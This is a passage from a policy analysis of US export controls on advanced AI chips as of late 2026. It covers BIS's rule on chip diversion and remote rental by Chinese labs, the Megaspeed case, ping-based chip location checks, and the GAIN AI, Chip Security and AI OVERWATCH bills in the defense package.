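The other requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, without creating a new worldwide system.

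Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft can therefore still receive chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license for the destination. If Microsoft rented more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese laboratory, the remote access requirement would apply, as it would to any company. The same goes for G42 and the other buyers on the UAE list.

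BIS also expects data centers, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by parties in a D:5 country or Macau. Confirming that the contract is with a Singaporean company, for example, is no longer enough. BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

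The rule also requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips they make for outside designers are restricted data center chips, unless they can show otherwise. Foundries have fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is from a country that faces a license requirement. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies to have their own AI chips made abroad.

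The rule has two transition periods. Shipments already on their way when it took effect have 30 days to arrive. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline as December 21, 2026. Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

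### A Malaysian data center before and after

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center has 2,000 H100s and rents all of them to a Chinese AI lab. Together the chips have a TPP of about 31.7 million.

Before November 19, 2026, the data center could in practice buy the chips without a license, and the rental did not need one either. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the rental's treatment to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. The laboratory received results, and no chip crossed a border for it. Only the catch-all controls might still have applied.

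Most of the industry, at least, understood the law this way. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the new rule about the legal status of past arrangements like this one. Operators that thought their old contracts were safe may want to review them.

After November 19, the data center has to deal with its existing chips and its future purchases separately.

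To keep serving the laboratory at the same scale, it needs a license by February 17, 2027. Without one, it would "face future export restrictions", which presumably means it would have trouble buying more chips. It could instead cut the laboratory's share to about 750 H100s, just under the threshold, and find other customers for the remaining 1,250.

Any new chips need a license because they are going to Malaysia, even if every customer is Malaysian. If the seller knows that the chips will help supply the laboratory above the threshold, the remote access requirement applies too. A later change of use needs its own license, so the data center cannot get a license for local customers and then hand the chips to the laboratory.

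Moving the business to Norway would remove only the requirement tied to Malaysia. The laboratory would still be Chinese, and the 12,000,000 TPP limit would still apply.

### Megaspeed and the gaps that remain

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) uses New York Times reporting to reconstruct how Megaspeed obtained the chips.

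Three weeks after BIS introduced its October 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a newly formed Singaporean entity. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without licenses because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

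Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have yet to establish what Nvidia knew. That may matter less for export controls than the design of the 2023 requirement, which depended on the buyer's ownership, a fact that a seller could get wrong or prefer not to examine. The November rule fixes this for Singapore by requiring a license regardless of who owns the buyer, unless the buyer is American. BIS would now see an application from a company like Megaspeed before the chips left.

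McGuire, who supports the rule, points to a gap in it. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Export controls do not stop anyone from selling AI chips inside the United States to a Chinese company. Aivres would now need a license to ship them on to Singapore, but BIS would depend on Aivres to apply for it.

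Nobody has published a reliable count of how many chips reached China by such routes. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in the SemiAnalysis report *No Red Flags*, estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At the 3.1 kilowatts per chip implied by Humain's plan, that would be around 480,000 chips, and more if many were older models that use less power. The estimate relies on the firm's own data, but even if it is several times too high, the true number would still exceed the 70,000 chips that Commerce authorized for G42 and Humain in November 2025.

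The rule has already affected the rental market. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, though some of those customers may be waiting for licenses. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and keep running finished models overseas. The threshold makes that plausible because training a leading model takes one large, tightly connected cluster, while a company can serve users from many small sites. An unlinked site with 700 H100s is under the limit.

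## The chip bills in Congress

BIS can rewrite its own rules quickly, as it did in January and November 2026. Several bills in Congress would put parts of chip policy into law, so that no administration could drop them without Congress. By early December 2026, three of these bills were close to passage as parts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often try to attach bills to it that might never get a separate vote.

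### The GAIN AI Act and the 2026 defense bill

The first attempt was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts). It would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips.

The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have required anyone seeking a license to send advanced chips to a country under a comprehensive US arms embargo, or to a "country of concern", to certify that US persons had a right of first refusal. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* explains that the seller would make this offer through a public notice, and that the countries of concern numbered about two dozen, including China. The seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests, according to *"America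 First" for AI Chips*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the seller could not offer foreign buyers a better price.

If a Chinese company had ordered 50,000 chips from Nvidia, Nvidia would first have had to offer them publicly, and American companies could have bought any or all of them. Nvidia also could not truthfully have signed the certificate while other American orders were unfilled, so in a shortage the priority would have worked much like a ban.

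Banks called the bill "simply an American first amendment". Supporters also wanted to act before Nvidia released its next product for China. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie pointed to the planned B30A, a chip more powerful than the H100. Microsoft, which buys chips in huge numbers, supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*.

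Nvidia argued that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem, because the company did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. If so, the certificate would have required little of Nvidia beyond paperwork. The White House had different objections. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, and Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) describes the administration's concern that it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals on sales to China. The bill did conflict with the China deals. The objection about world markets would have been stronger against a bill that covered every foreign buyer, which is how Tom's Hardware interpreted the September 2025 draft in *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*.

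The Senate passed its version of the 2026 NDAA, which included GAIN AI, on October 9, 2025. The House version did not, and negotiators left the measure out of the final law, which took effect that December. The Hill (2025) reported resistance from the White House. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill.

Part of the idea survived in BIS's January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders. Banks's office credits GAIN AI for that condition, but BIS could remove it with another regulation.

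### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act covers what happens to chips after they leave the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the bill's action history, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, lists a 42–0 vote.

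The committee's version of the *Chip Security Act* gave the Commerce Department more time and more choice than the original bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The later wording compared below comes from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post that quotes it at length.

| | May 2025 text | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | Commerce must require security mechanisms within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
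| What counts | Location verification for every exported chip | One of several mechanisms, such as on-site audits or location checks, as Commerce decides |
| Reporting | License holders must report credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or suffered tampering | A rule must require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination |
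| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce studies them within one year and must impose any suitable ones within two more | Commerce studies them within two years and may impose suitable ones within two more |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement would take effect by about June 2027 under the original deadlines and by December 2027 under the committee's. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030.

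The committee's text was stricter on reporting in one respect. A failed check would itself lead to a report, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, whereas under the original text an exporter that heard nothing about its chips had nothing to report.

Huizenga softened this in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a draft dated June 28, 2026 that he offered for the House defense bill. Under the draft, the final rule "may" include a reporting requirement. Commerce would first assess the available mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days, and its requirements would have to follow its own recommendations. Commerce could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The draft also does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to foundries that only manufacture chips for others, so the work would fall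 mainly on designers such as Nvidia and on the companies that sell and run their chips.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

One mechanism in the bill is "ping-based" location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a query and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another computer cannot answer in its place.

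Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. A reply that takes 25 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 2,500 km, which does not rule out mainland China.

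The reply time gives only a maximum distance, because cables take detours and networks get congested. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply can clear a chip of suspicion. A slow reply does not prove that anyone has moved the chip, which explains why the committee's text allowed time to investigate before a report.

Location checks need to be more precise near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within about a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, so chips in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting them.

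### The objections to tracking chips

Nvidia said publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A feature that lets one party check or control a chip remotely might let an attacker do the same. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

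That reply goes a little further than the text. The June draft says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (restricting a chip to a set area) or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. The bill therefore can't be read as an order to install such features, but it doesn't limit Commerce's other powers. Nvidia had better grounds for concern in May 2025, when the bill directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The June draft has no such instruction and says it does not mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

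Cost is harder to judge because the bill leaves the estimate to Commerce. The June draft would let Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

Rehman, who supports tracking and claims no legal expertise, objects that the deadlines are too long. They are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner. Another complaint is that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. With advance notice, a reseller that had sent its servers to China could borrow others before the auditors came. The text does not prevent Commerce from choosing surprise inspections.

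Nvidia has since weakened the argument that tracking is impractical. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" abroad (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a program that can track processors so that the US government can audit them. But a company policy is easier to reverse than a law, and it would not bind Nvidia's competitors.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

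The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of the most powerful chips to countries of concern for a fixed period and give Congress a role in reviewing licenses for weaker ones. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill. In the committee's January 2026 debate, he said the chips were "not about kids playing Halo on their televisions" but about future warfare, ArcaMax reported. His revised bill drew partly on technical advice from the administration. Democrats on the committee supported it after an amendment added a two-year ban on sales, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove.

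Banks introduced a Senate version in late April with Warren and four other cosponsors, two from each party. By July negotiators had cut the ban, which covers chips in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell, to 18 months. If the bill were signed in late December 2026 and the ban began then, it would run until June 2028.

BIS already has a policy of refusing licenses for Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mostly keep the agency from reversing that policy, for example as part of a trade deal. The immediate cost to Nvidia looks small. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

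For weaker chips such as the H200, licenses would remain possible. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) lists what Commerce would have to certify to Congress before approving one:

- The export will not undermine American supply or divert foundry capacity.
- It will not violate existing controls on end users and end uses.
- It will not help unauthorized parties use the chips remotely.

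These conditions resemble those in BIS's January rule. Under that rule, exporters make their case to BIS, whereas the bill would make Commerce accountable to Congress. The bill would also prohibit blanket approvals for countries of concern.

Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes this as a 30-day window in which Congress could block the license. To do so, both chambers would normally have to pass a resolution, which the president could veto. The notice would therefore give members time to object publicly and press Commerce to reconsider, but it would rarely let them stop a sale that the president wanted.

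Two other bills cover activities that chip export licenses do not. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit authority to control the use of restricted chips over a network, as it controls their export. BIS's November 2026 rule covers rental indirectly, through the sale of chips to data centers, and a statute would give that policy a firmer legal basis. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China and give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their own controls.

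### Which bills would reach the Gulf

Of these bills, only the Chip Security Act would apply to every advanced chip sold to the Gulf, because it covers exports to any foreign country, whether or not the seller needs a license. G42's chips would therefore be subject to tracking even though G42 is exempt from licensing.

The burden could vary by buyer. Under the June draft, Commerce could accept periodic statements from an American company that it still controls its chips, so Microsoft might satisfy the requirement for a data center in Abu Dhabi without location checks. Humain could use that route only if Commerce judged it reliable. The bill might eventually help Gulf buyers too, since Commerce would have to consider recommending looser export controls for countries whose chips carry security mechanisms.

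The sales ban in AI OVERWATCH applies to China and other countries of concern, so it would not affect the UAE or Saudi Arabia. But Faisal reports that the version headed for the defense bill also includes language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, that targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. A Gulf data center with Chinese customers could be covered by that provision or by the Remote Access Security Act. GAIN AI would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and the other countries of concern, and the MATCH Act is about China's chip industry.

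### The 2027 defense bill

In July 2026 the Senate managers of the 2027 NDAA added AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to their amendment, a package of changes that senators usually adopt together. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three. The bills faced significant opposition across the technology industry, and the administration had not publicly taken a position, according to a news report reposted on Senator Jim Banks' website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). Beijing objected within days, calling the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

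Senate Democrats voted on July 14 against beginning debate on the defense bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

Leaders of both chambers nevertheless agreed to include the three measures. According to Faisal, the last lawmaker whose approval they still needed was Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Scott signaled his support for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

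The same day, Scott's committee questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks reminded him of the campaign against GAIN AI and asked why he was now saying he was "for it". Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was referring to.

As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text of the defense package, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Congress dropped GAIN AI from the 2026 bill at the same stage, even though the full Senate had passed that measure. Unlike GAIN AI, the new measures have the agreement of the leaders in both chambers, but both chambers must still pass the final bill and President Trump must sign it.
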